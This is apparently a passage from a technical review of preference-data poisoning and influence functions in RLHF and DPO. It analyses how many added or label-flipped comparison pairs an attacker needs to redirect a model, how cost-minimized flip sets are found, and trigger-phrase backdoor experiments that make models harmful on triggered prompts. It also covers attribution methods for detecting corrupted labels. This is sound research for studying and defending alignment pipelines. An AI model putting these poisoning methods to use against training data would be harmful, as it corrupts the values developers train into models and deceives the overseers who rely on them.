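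The assumption also conflicts with the limit on feature length. Two vectors of length at most 1 can't differ by more than 2, so a DPO pair can reach the ideal margin of 1.28 only if $\beta D$ is at least 0.64. With $\beta = 0.1$, $D = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the formula gives 36 pairs, but the attacker needs at least 112 even with the longest feature difference allowed. This conflict invalidates the upper bounds but not the lower bounds, because restricting the attacker can only raise the number of pairs needed.

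### Whether DPO is harder to redirect than RLHF

Now suppose the dataset already has $N$ honest pairs. They may resist the attack, and Nika and colleagues bound the number of added pairs that suffices for RLHF by $(\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2N\|\omega^\dagger\|)/0.278$. For DPO they prove a lower bound. In the attacker's best case, the honest pairs happen to be ones the attacker would have added anyway, so the bound is the earlier count minus $N$. Dividing one bound by the other gives their comparison theorem. Leaving out rounding and the tolerance for a near miss, it is

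$$n_{\text{DPO}}\ \ge\ \kappa\,n_{\text{RLHF}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda D^2-0.278\,N}{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2N\|\omega^\dagger\|}.$$

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to redirect relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model.

The theorem is uninformative when κ is zero or negative. With λ = 1 and 10,000 honest pairs, this happens for any target within a distance of about 53. Nika and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, since an attacker's target often differs greatly from the reference model. But a positive κ doesn't show that DPO is harder to redirect. With κ = 0.1, for example, the theorem is consistent with DPO needing only a tenth as many pairs as RLHF.

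If the policy and the reward model use the same features, the reward that makes the target optimal is $\omega^\dagger=\beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, so RLHF's target also moves further away as $D$ grows. At β = 0.1, κ then exceeds 1 only when $D$ is above roughly 2,020. At that distance, the policy's log-odds between two responses could differ from the reference model's by as much as 4,040.

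With no honest pairs the theorem looks much stronger. κ is then $1/\beta^2$ at every distance, so at β = 0.1 DPO needs 100 times as many added pairs. This advantage comes from the penalty. DPO's implied reward parameters are $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, and in those units its penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2=\frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\,\|\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\|^2.$$

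The same λ therefore penalizes DPO 100 times more strongly than the reward model. If DPO used $\lambda\beta^2$ instead, the two methods would have the same loss, and the attacker would need the same number of pairs for both, with or without honest data. This equivalence depends on the reward model and the policy sharing the same features. The usual DPO loss has no such penalty, and at λ = 0 the theorem is vacuous at every distance. The theorem is correct for two learners with equal λ, but it gives little reason to expect DPO, as developers use it, to resist redirection better than RLHF.

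### Swapping the labels of existing pairs

A malicious annotator can usually label responses but not write them. Nika and colleagues left this case to later work, and Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied it for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They describe the earlier paper as showing that the number of pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. However, only the upper bounds grow this way, and the lower bound for DPO falls as the dataset grows.

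Their main theorem is that flipping a label shifts the gradient of a log-linear DPO loss by the same vector, $\beta\,\Delta\psi$, at every value of θ. For any policy, a flip shifts the gradient by β times the pair's direction $g$, because the pair's weights before and after the flip add up to 1. In a log-linear policy, $g$ is $\Delta\psi$, which doesn't change during training. In a linear reward model, a flip shifts the gradient for the reward parameters by $\Delta\psi$, without the β, and the effect on the policy depends on the reinforcement learning stage.

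The theorem leads directly to a minimum number of flips. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean DPO loss, summed over all pairs and including the penalty, at the target parameters $\theta^\dagger$. It is zero if clean training would end at the target anyway. Otherwise, the flips have to cancel it, so the vectors $\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$ of the flipped pairs must add up to $-g^\dagger$. Each has length at most $2\beta$, so

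$$\text{number of flips}\ \ge\ \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}.$$

The attacker reaches this minimum only if the feature differences of the flipped pairs all have the maximum length and point the same way. Yang, Xu and Lai prove a second bound that takes direction into account. Suppose $g^\dagger$ is ten times as long as the largest single shift. Ten aligned flips could cancel it, but if the feature differences were all at right angles, it would take at least 100. Real data lie in between. In a random set of 401 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, the largest cosine between two pairs' shifts was 0.807, which gives a bound of 12 flips. In a set chosen for its diversity, it was 0.263, which raises the bound to 19. An attack may not exist at all, because the attacker can flip only pairs that are in the dataset. Deciding whether any set of flips would work is NP-hard in general,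 meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

They also retrained a log-linear policy on 50 of these pairs with seven labels flipped. The absolute differences in probability between the resulting policy and the clean one summed to 0.224. The experiment confirms that a few flips can move such a policy. However, the researchers picked the flips first and defined the target as the policy those flips produced, so an attacker who starts with a specific target might need many more.

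### Different flips that train the same model

Each flip's shift is fixed, so any two sets of flips whose shifts have the same sum produce the same trained model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to find the fewest flips that produce a given reward model when the features are fixed.

An attack on 1,000 pairs with identical feature differences might relabel 60 of them in one direction and 40 in the other. The reward model depends only on the total, so 20 flips in the first direction would have the same effect. An attack also needs fewer flips if it chooses pairs with longer feature differences. One flip of a pair whose difference has length 1 can replace five flips of pairs whose differences point the same way but have length 0.2.

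Kusaka and colleagues turn this into a convex optimization problem and prove upper and lower bounds on its solution. The number of flips can be reduced most when the reward model has few features relative to the number of pairs, since many different patterns of labels then have the same total. Their proofs assume that the attacker can change the probability of each label by any fraction and that training minimizes the expected loss. With one or a few labels per pair, an attacker can only flip whole labels, so the real minimum may be higher.

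### Why a small β both weakens and strengthens a flip

Yang, Xu and Lai note that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so the attacker may need more flips to cancel a given $g^\dagger$. This is true for a fixed $g^\dagger$, but $g^\dagger$ also changes with β, so it does not contradict the exact solutions, where one flipped vote between two responses moved the DPO policy further at a small β.

As before, the optimum moves by roughly the gradient shift divided by the curvature. Suppose all $n$ pairs compare the same two responses, with a feature difference of length 1, and a share $p$ of the votes favour response A. The curvature is $\beta^2C+\lambda$, where $C=n\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is close to $np(1-p)$ when λ is small. One flip therefore moves the log-odds by about

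$$\frac{\beta}{\beta^2C+\lambda}.$$

If λ is much smaller than $\beta^2C$, this is about $1/(\beta C)$, so a smaller β increases the flip's effect. If λ is much larger, it is about $\beta/\lambda$, so a smaller β reduces the effect. For a given λ and $C$, a flip has the most effect at $\beta=\sqrt{\lambda/C}$.

RLHF behaves differently because its λ penalizes the reward parameters. A flip moves the reward gap by about $1/(C+\lambda)$, which doesn't involve β, and the policy then divides the gap by β. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proves a general form of this second step. If every reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$, every log-probability under the optimal policy changes by at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$.

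The table shows results for 100 votes that start evenly split and a reference model that is equally likely to write either response. Each cell gives the change in log-odds from flipping one vote, then the number of flips needed to raise the log-odds to 2, where the policy writes A 88% of the time.

| β | DPO, λ = 0 | DPO, λ = 1 | RLHF, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04; 39 flips | 0.038; 41 flips | 0.038; 41 flips |
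| 0.1 | 0.40; 5 flips | 0.08; 25 flips | 0.38; 6 flips |
| 0.01 | 4.0; 1 flip | 0.01; impossible | 3.8; 1 flip |

At β = 0.01 with the penalty, DPO would need 201 flips, but only 50 votes favour B. The flip counts come from dividing $g^\dagger$ by the shift of one flip:

$$\frac{g^\dagger}{\beta}=100\big(\sigma(2\beta)-\tfrac12\big)+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The first term comes from the votes and shrinks as β falls. Only the penalty's term grows. The table also shows the effect of λ described in the comparison theorem. With equal penalties, DPO is harder to redirect than RLHF at small β, but the difference disappears without the penalty.

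Stopping training early has a similar effect to a large λ. In a follow-up, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai bound the distance between attacked and clean parameters after $T$ steps of gradient descent. They prove the bound for a version of DPO with a defence against flips, but the same form holds without one:

$$\frac{b}{\mu}\Big(1-(1-\eta\mu)^T\Big).$$

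Here $b$ is an upper limit on how far the attack shifts the gradient, μ is the smallest curvature, η is the learning rate and $T$ is the number of steps. The shift is proportional to β and the curvature is roughly proportional to β². After a few steps the bound is about $\eta Tb$, so a smaller β lowers it. After many steps the bound approaches $b/\mu$, and a smaller β raises it. In the even-vote example without a penalty, plain gradient descent at β = 0.1 needs about 100 times as many steps as at β = 1 to cover the same share of the distance to its solution. A flip at β = 0.1 therefore has a tenth of the effect it has at β = 1 early on, but ten times the effect at the end. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, so the point at which the flip's effect becomes larger at β = 0.1 than at β = 1 will be different in a real run.

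### From log-linear policies to deep networks

The results for linear reward models apply exactly in one practical case, when developers freeze a language model and train only a final linear layer to output rewards, because the features are then fixed. These results describe only the reward model, not the policy trained on its scores.

When training updates the whole network, a flip still shifts the DPO gradient by exactly $\beta g$, but $g$ changes as the parameters do. An attacker could compute every pair's $g$ at the target and choose flips that cancel $g^\dagger$ there. Yang, Xu and Lai point out that this only guarantees a zero gradient at the target. A deep network's loss can have many such points, and training may end at another one or move past the target without stopping. The follow-up paper includes tests on small nonlinear policies, which it describes as preliminary.

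Large networks also have far more parameters than there are preference pairs, which changes the answer in two ways. If no pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the others', every pattern of labels has a different total, and the savings that Kusaka and colleagues describe disappear. Such a model can also fit every label if each pair has only one. Without a penalty, the DPO loss then has no finite optimum for a flipped label to move by $1/\beta$, and the proofs don't show whether a smaller $\beta$ would make a flip move the policy more or less.

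The linear results should be a fair approximation if fine-tuning changes the network so little that each pair's $g$ stays nearly constant. To test this in a given run, one could compute $g$ for a sample of pairs before and after training. If $g$ has barely changed, its value at the reference model can replace $\Delta\psi$ in the formulas above. If it has changed a lot, the calculated number of flips could be too high or too low, and the only reliable way to find the real number is to corrupt some labels and retrain.

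## Influence functions for reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning

An influence function uses gradients from a single trained model to estimate how leaving out any one preference pair would change the model. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

### From leave-one-out retraining to a formula

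Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on pair $i$, and suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the total loss $L(\theta)=\sum_j\ell_j(\theta)$. To remove pair $i$ gradually, subtract $\varepsilon\,\ell_i$ from the total and raise ε from 0 to 1. The minimum moves as ε grows, and at each point it satisfies

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

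Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=\nabla\ell_i$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the parameters keep moving at this initial rate until the pair is gone, then

$$\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta),\qquad\text{and any quantity } f(\theta)\text{ changes by about}\quad \nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

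The quantity $f$ could be the log-probability of one response, but more often it is the loss on a validation set of labelled pairs kept out of training. A training pair is then helpful if removing it raises the validation loss, and harmful if removing it lowers that loss.

In the two-response example, 100 annotators vote between A and B, and β is 0.1. If A has 60 votes, the formula predicts that removing one of them lowers DPO's log-odds by 0.167, and the exact decrease is 0.168. But if A has 99 votes and B has one, the formula predicts that removing B's vote raises the log-odds by 10, when in fact they become infinite. The estimate extrapolates linearly from the current solution, so it is least reliable for a pair whose information appears nowhere else in the data.

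The inverse Hessian reduces a pair's influence along directions that other pairs already constrain. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Pair P has the gradient (1, 0), pair Q has (0, 1), and the validation gradient is (1, 0.1). A plain dot product with the validation gradient scores P at 1 and Q at 0.1. With the inverse Hessian, P scores 0.01 and Q still scores 0.1, so the ranking reverses. Removing P would change little because many other pairs also constrain the first parameter.

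### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. Large networks usually meet neither condition, and DPO with one label per pair may have no finite minimum. Researchers therefore add a small constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian, a step called damping. This has the same effect as adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their current values.

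The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, even though most of these studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained only 0.12% of a one-billion-parameter model this way, but that still left 1.2 million parameters and a Hessian with about 1.4 trillion entries. They avoided building it by using the conjugate gradient method, which solves $(H+\lambda I)\,x=\nabla f$ for the vector $x$ by repeatedly improving a guess. Each step requires only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes little more computation than an ordinary gradient.

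Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used a faster approximation called DataInf:

$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(I-\frac{v_jv_j^{\top}}{\lambda+v_j^{\top}v_j}\Big),\qquad v_j=\nabla\ell_j.$$

Each term in the sum, divided by λ, is the exact inverse of $\lambda I+v_jv_j^{\top}$, the damped curvature that pair $j$ alone would produce. DataInf therefore averages the inverses of these matrices instead of inverting their average, which would be the correct calculation. The results can differ a lot. For example, with a single parameter, λ = 1 and two pairs whose squared gradients are 0 and 100, inverting the average gives 0.02 and averaging the inverses gives 0.50. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case error grows with the size of each layer, and that nobody can check the actual error on a large model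 because the exact calculation is infeasible.

Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix takes the least compute and leaves the dot product of two gradients. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approximation for DPO.

### The formula for DPO

The DPO gradient on pair $i$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,g_i$. Using this for both the training pair and the validation pairs gives the change in validation loss from removing pair $i$:

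$$\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_i)\;\Big(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j\in V}\sigma(-m_j)\,g_j\Big)^{\!\top}H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $V$ is the validation set. The bracket is the direction that most quickly improves the validation pairs, with those the model gets wrong counting most. A training pair is therefore influential if it has a low margin and its $g_i$ lies along that direction, or against it, after the Hessian has discounted what other pairs cover. For a label flip, the weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ drops out.

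If the identity replaces $H$, what remains is the one-step cross-effect between pairs, $\beta^2\sigma(-m_i)\,g_j^{\top}g_i$, averaged over the validation pairs with their weights. The identity version therefore describes the start of a training run better than its end. It also gives the wrong dependence on β. For a log-linear policy without a penalty, the DPO Hessian is

$$H=\beta^2\sum_j\sigma(m_j)\,\sigma(-m_j)\,g_jg_j^{\top}.$$

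With this Hessian, a pair's effect on a log-probability is proportional to $1/\beta$ when the margins are the same, as in the exact solutions, while replacing it with the identity makes the effect proportional to $\beta$, as it is after a few training steps. Scores based on the identity can be used to rank pairs within one run, but not to compare a pair's influence across values of $\beta$ or between DPO and SFT.

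### Two steps for RLHF

In RLHF, the first step is an ordinary influence function for the reward model. Removing pair $i$ changes the reward of any response $y$, to any prompt, by about

$$\delta r(y)=-\sigma(-m_i)\;\nabla_\phi r(y)^{\top}H_\phi^{-1}\big[\nabla_\phi r(y_w)-\nabla_\phi r(y_l)\big]_i,$$

where $m_i$ is now the reward model's margin on the pair and $H_\phi$ is the Hessian of its loss.

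For the second step, take the logarithm of the closed-form optimal policy, $\log\pi^*(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta-\log Z$. The reward changes the first of these terms not at all, the second by $\delta r(y)/\beta$, and the third by the average of $\delta r/\beta$ over the policy's own responses. To first order, therefore,

$$\delta\log\pi^*(y)=\frac{\delta r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[\delta r(y')\big]}{\beta}.$$

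Because of the subtraction, the policy for a prompt does not change if removing a pair raises the reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount. The effect of a change also depends on how common the response is. Suppose the policy produces A 80% of the time, B 15%, C 4% and D 1%, and that β = 0.1. If A's reward falls by 0.02, A becomes about 4% less likely, and B, C and D each become about 17% more likely although their rewards did not change. If D's reward falls by 0.02 instead, D becomes about 18% less likely and the probabilities of the others hardly change.

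The first-order formula works only when $\delta r$ is small compared with β. If D's reward rises by 0.5, the formula puts D's new probability at 141%, which is impossible. The exact change is

$$\frac{\delta r(y)}{\beta}-\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[e^{\delta r(y')/\beta}\big],$$

and it raises D from 1% to 60%. A reward error of 0.5 would look modest in a reward model evaluation.

With a linear reward model and a log-linear policy that share the same features, the two-step formula and the DPO formula give the same result. The gradient of the policy's log-probability is then the response's features minus their average under the policy, which is the same subtraction as in the two-step formula, and both effects are scaled by $1/\beta$. In deep networks the results differ, because the reward model and the policy may treat different texts as similar. For example, a comparison of two emails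 to professors could affect other formal emails through the reward model, but other replies about deadlines through DPO.

### Searching for harmful labels in reward models

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can find bad labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and made two versions, each imitating a habit of careless annotators. In one, they swapped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In the other, they swapped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, which flatters or agrees with the user. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on each version and scored every pair by its influence on a validation set without the bias.

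The length scores had an AUC of 0.80, which means a randomly chosen swapped pair scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched pair 80% of the time. For sycophancy, the AUC was 0.711. Other scoring methods, such as the distance between a training pair and the validation pairs, reached about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores found more swapped pairs than GPT-4o did, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

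These results depend on knowing what to look for. The validation set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which the better response was also short, so the scores would pick out pairs that reward length. GPT-4o had the more general task of judging which response was more helpful. A validation set of only 50 pairs was enough, but drawing the validation set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.62.

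The method also found errors in the original HH-RLHF labels. Min and colleagues applied the length detector to these labels and had people inspect the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. The inspectors judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random sample, the corresponding figures were 13, 69 and 18. A harmful score is therefore a good reason to check a label, but it does not prove the label wrong. In some correctly labelled pairs the preferred answer is long, and these can score as harmful because the validation set is made up of short answers.

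A second experiment gives an idea of the combined effect of many label changes. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a non-expert who weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. The non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs. They then used influence scores on the expert's 432 pairs to adjust the non-expert's weights. Correcting the labels this way raised agreement between the two simulated labellers by 15.8%, but raised the reward model's accuracy on the expert's labels by only 2.2%.

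Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested whether removing harmful pairs improves a reward model. They used about 8,500 pairs from TL;DR, OpenAI's collection of human comparisons between summaries. To save computation, they kept only short summaries and left out the source texts, so the model had to predict which summary people preferred from the summaries alone. They scored each pair by its influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful ones and retrained the model from scratch.

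Accuracy rose most, by 1.5%, when 10% of the pairs (about 850) were removed. The gain was not statistically significant, and with a test set of 1,000 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Because the experiment removed the 850 pairs together, it also provides no evidence about the effect of any one of them.

Removing the most helpful pairs had a much larger effect. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the best 30% as ranked by the plain gradient dot product, the retrained model was no better than chance, whereas using the influence function's ranking lowered accuracy only to about 56%. They suggest that curvature matters for recognizing harmful pairs but not helpful ones. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the two rankings largely overlapped on the worst pairs but differed on the best. If both methods remove nearly the same harmful pairs,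 the small difference in accuracy afterwards is probably noise.

Both studies estimate influence only on the reward model. They compute validation loss on a fixed set of texts, whereas the policy depends on the rewards for its own responses. A label that distorts the rewards for long, flattering replies will affect the policy greatly if it often produces a mix of flattering and plain replies, and hardly at all if it never produces flattering ones. The influence scores also omit β, which determines how strongly the optimal policy changes when the reward changes. Estimating a pair's effect on an RLHF policy would require computing $\delta r$ on the policy's own responses and then carrying out the second step.

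### Which pairs help DPO

Zhang and colleagues scored preference pairs for DPO, where a single calculation covers every step from the preference label to the policy. They sampled 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback and used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B. After each of five epochs of DPO, they ranked the training pairs from most harmful to most helpful, split them into thirds, and continued training on each third separately.

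As expected, training on the lowest third raised the loss on the test pairs and pushed their average margin below zero. With the highest third, the average margin kept rising, but the loss fell at first and then rose. This can happen if a few test pairs gain very large margins while the margins of many others shrink, because the DPO loss falls very little when an already large margin grows. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily.

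Zhang and colleagues conclude that pairs with middling influence are the most valuable. They argue that preference labels are subjective, so the validation gradient is an imperfect guide and the pairs most closely aligned with it fit its quirks. The missing Hessian could be another cause. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one pair from a full dataset, but the experiment trained only on about 1,700 pairs with similar scores. The pairs with the highest scores may mostly push in the same direction, and a plain dot product does not discount such repetition. Repeating the experiment with a better approximation to the inverse Hessian would help separate the two explanations. Since loss and margin depend only on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, neither would reveal likelihood displacement.

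Even with the identity approximation, scoring the 5,000 pairs for the Llama model took about ten hours on one high-end processor. Zhang and colleagues therefore devised a substitute that took five minutes and required no gradients. For each pair, they calculated the DPO margin and the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. They kept the pair if both numbers fell in the middle of their ranges.

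The margin was positively correlated with the influence score (0.67 on the Llama model), even though a pair's weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls as its margin $m$ grows. The likely reason is that pairs with negative margins tend to contradict the rest of the data. Their influence on the validation loss is harmful, and their large weight increases the harm.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained five models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters on pairs selected from the full UltraFeedback dataset. A language model compared each trained model with its SFT version on four benchmarks. The selected pairs made up between 52% and 64% of the data. Training on them instead of the full dataset raised the win rate by an average of 13.58% in relative terms, or about 9 percentage points based on the reported win rates. For example, the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO rose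 from 78.4% to 87.1% on AlpacaEval. A random selection of the same size usually did about as well as the full dataset or slightly worse, so the gain came from the choice of pairs and not from the shorter training.

It is less certain how much of the benefit came from estimating influence. On the smallest model, selecting pairs by the full gradient score worked about as well as selecting them by the substitute, with win rates on UltraFeedback prompts of 85.4% and 86.1% respectively, compared with 75.3% for training on all the data. But the selection often still beat full-data training after Zhang and colleagues had flipped 40% of the validation labels, which suggests much of the benefit came from dropping pairs with extreme margins. They also tuned the cut-offs, and the share of data they kept differed between models.

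They also argue that a pair's value depends on the model. The sets of pairs selected for different models overlapped only partly, though more within the Pythia family than between families. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's quality ratings, which are the same for every model, lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate on one benchmark from 62.1% to 52.2%. These results support selecting data separately for each model. They are weaker evidence that the same pair helps one model and harms another, because testing that would require removing the pair from both models' training data and retraining.

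### Attributing the policy to sampled responses

During reinforcement learning, the training examples are responses that the policy has just generated. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual influence function does not apply. Training on each response changes the policy, which changes the responses it samples next. Removing one response therefore changes the later ones, but the derivation above assumes that the rest of the dataset stays fixed.

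Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by examining one round of PPO at a time, in which the policy trains on a fixed batch of samples. They use a method called TracIn, which adds up the effects of the individual steps that used an example:

$$\text{score}(z)=\sum_{\text{steps using }z}\eta\;\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\ell(\theta,z).$$

In tests on simple games, the most harmful samples were those where PPO wrongly estimated whether an action was better or worse than expected. For instance, giving a poor move a positive estimate trains the policy to repeat it. A reward model trained on a faulty label could cause the same kind of error by scoring a bad response too highly.

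*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation over several rounds. Leaving a sample out of one update shifts the parameters by $\eta\nabla\ell$ divided by the batch size. Each later step multiplies the shift by $I-\eta H$, which gradually shrinks it in directions where the loss curves upwards. If training used the same example at every step, these fading shifts would add up to $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$, the ordinary influence function. PPO uses each sample for only one round, so its effect is a one-time shift that fades or spreads as training continues. A second term accounts for how the shift changes what the policy samples later.

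To check the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed groups of samples from two rounds of training on simulated robots, retrained with fresh sampling, and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlations were weak, at 0.19 on one task and 0.22 on the other, but better than those of the alternatives, including TracIn at 0.06 and 0.14. Including the effect on later sampling made no measurable difference over two rounds. This effect might matter more over a long run, but they leave open when it would dominate.

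They also used the scores to filter samples while training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic. Filtering reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' method. The rewards came from an existing toxicity classifier, so the scores measured the influence of the model's own responses but not of any human comparison.

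*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies a similar filter to reasoning tasks. In each round, the model writes eight answers to each of 64 questions and earns a reward for correct results. Each answer, together with its reward, is a rollout. The filter scores each answer by the dot product of its PPO gradient with the SFT gradient on a set of worked human solutions. It discards answers with negative scores and gives more weight to those with high scores. On five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the filtered version did significantly better than SFT, PPO and GRPO in 36 of 45 comparisons. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the share of correct answers rose from 55.7% under PPO to 68.3% with the filter.

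The filter was useful, but its scores may not measure influence. Steering PPO towards human solutions adds information that ordinary PPO lacks, so it could help even if the scores were poor estimates of the effect of removing an answer. The scores do carry information, since discarding half the answers at random did worse in a test on the smallest model. The reported errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they would not include variation between training runs.

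### Testing attribution against a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether such scores can identify the responses that taught a model a particular behaviour. These responses are normally unknown, so Nautiyal designed an experiment in which they were known. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from ten examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus, which they earned if they contained "QZXBT". The responses that earned the bonus were the known cause of the behaviour.

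Retraining confirmed the cause in an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment. Nautiyal tested each model on 20 prompts containing "frobnitz". Retraining without the boosted responses reduced the share of "QZXBT" answers by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different random seeds. Leaving out the same number of other responses made no difference in any run. The other reinforcement learning studies mostly lack this kind of group leave-out test for language models.

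Nautiyal then checked whether gradient methods could find the boosted responses in BehaviorTrace, the test suite released with the paper. At first they seemed to. When the methods gave one score to each training step, the responses they picked were over four times as likely to be boosted ones as a random choice. But ranking the steps by the size of their gradient, with no reference to "QZXBT", did just as well:

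| Share of picks that were boosted responses | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Gradient size alone reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs. It did well because a prompt contributes no gradient in GRPO if all its responses earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with boosted responses also had larger gradients. When Nautiyal compared only early steps that had produced some gradient, every method fell to about chance.

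Scoring each response separately is a fairer test, but its results were unstable. After Nautiyal controlled for how likely the model was to write each response anyway, the targeted method separated responses with the behaviour from those without it in two of three runs, with AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63. Gradient size also separated them in two of three runs, with AUCs of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. On a fresh set of responses from the second model, the targeted method's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. The strength of the behaviour also varied under identical settings, from 40% of test prompts to all of them.

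A single token gave a more consistent signal. In all three runs, the gradient of "QZXBT" pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient of the behaviour, provided that Nautiyal measured the behaviour's gradient where the word occurred in real responses. In a whole response, the gradients of the other tokens obscure this signal. The same could happen with preference pairs when the annotator's choice depends on a few words of a long reply.

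These results come from one small model, one planted word and one algorithm. Nautiyal notes that the problem with gradient size is specific to how GRPO normalizes rewards and may differ under PPO or DPO. In DPO, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ can also produce large gradients, so ranking pairs by gradient size alone would be a sensible check there too, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

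### Linking a comparison to the policy

The reward-model studies trace a reward back to a comparison, and the reinforcement learning studies trace the policy back to a sampled response. The two could be joined. In a basic policy-gradient step with $N$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to one prompt, where the average reward serves as the baseline, removing a comparison from the reward model's data would change the step by

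$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\big(\delta r(y_s)-\overline{\delta r}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x),$$

where $\overline{\delta r}$ is the average change over the $N$ responses. This is the sampled counterpart of the two-step formula, and it takes into account what the optimal-policy version leaves out. If a comparison affects only the reward of response D, which the policy writes 1% of the time, a step with eight samples has a 92% chance of missing D, and the comparison then has no effect on that step. Following the change through a full run would require repeating this at every step and tracking how the policy's later samples shift.

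None of these studies carries out that calculation or compares the influence of the same pair under SFT, DPO and RLHF. Zhang and colleagues come closest. Their selection rule produced an average gain of about 10 percentage points with DPO and 8 with SLiC. This shows that the rule is useful for both direct preference methods, but they do not report whether it chose the same pairs for each, or whether a given pair had a larger effect under one of them.

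Such a comparison would need the same pairs, the same starting model and the same $f$, for example the log-probability of a fixed set of responses. It would also need some real retraining under each algorithm, because errors in the Hessian could differ between algorithms. Removing groups of pairs would be more practical than removing one at a time, because run-to-run variation as large as Nautiyal found could easily hide the effect of a single pair.

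## Experiments that corrupt selected pairs and retrain

Researchers can test how many comparisons it takes to change a real language model by corrupting some of them and retraining. Most who do this are worried about dishonest annotators, but their results also show how sensitive each training method is to its labels. In most of these experiments, the prompts of the pairs with flipped labels share a fixed phrase, called a trigger. The researchers compare the trained model's answers with and without the trigger, so each model serves as its own control.

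### Selected and random flips under DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, used 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and three models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They flipped between 0.1% and 5% of the labels and trained each model with DPO at β = 0.1 for two to five epochs. They chose the pairs to flip at random in some runs, and in others they chose the pairs with the highest DPO margins under a model first trained on clean data.

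Each model then answered 200 test prompts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers to triggered prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. A reward model trained on clean data measured how much worse these answers were than the answers to the same prompts without the trigger. The table shows part of the results for Llama 2.

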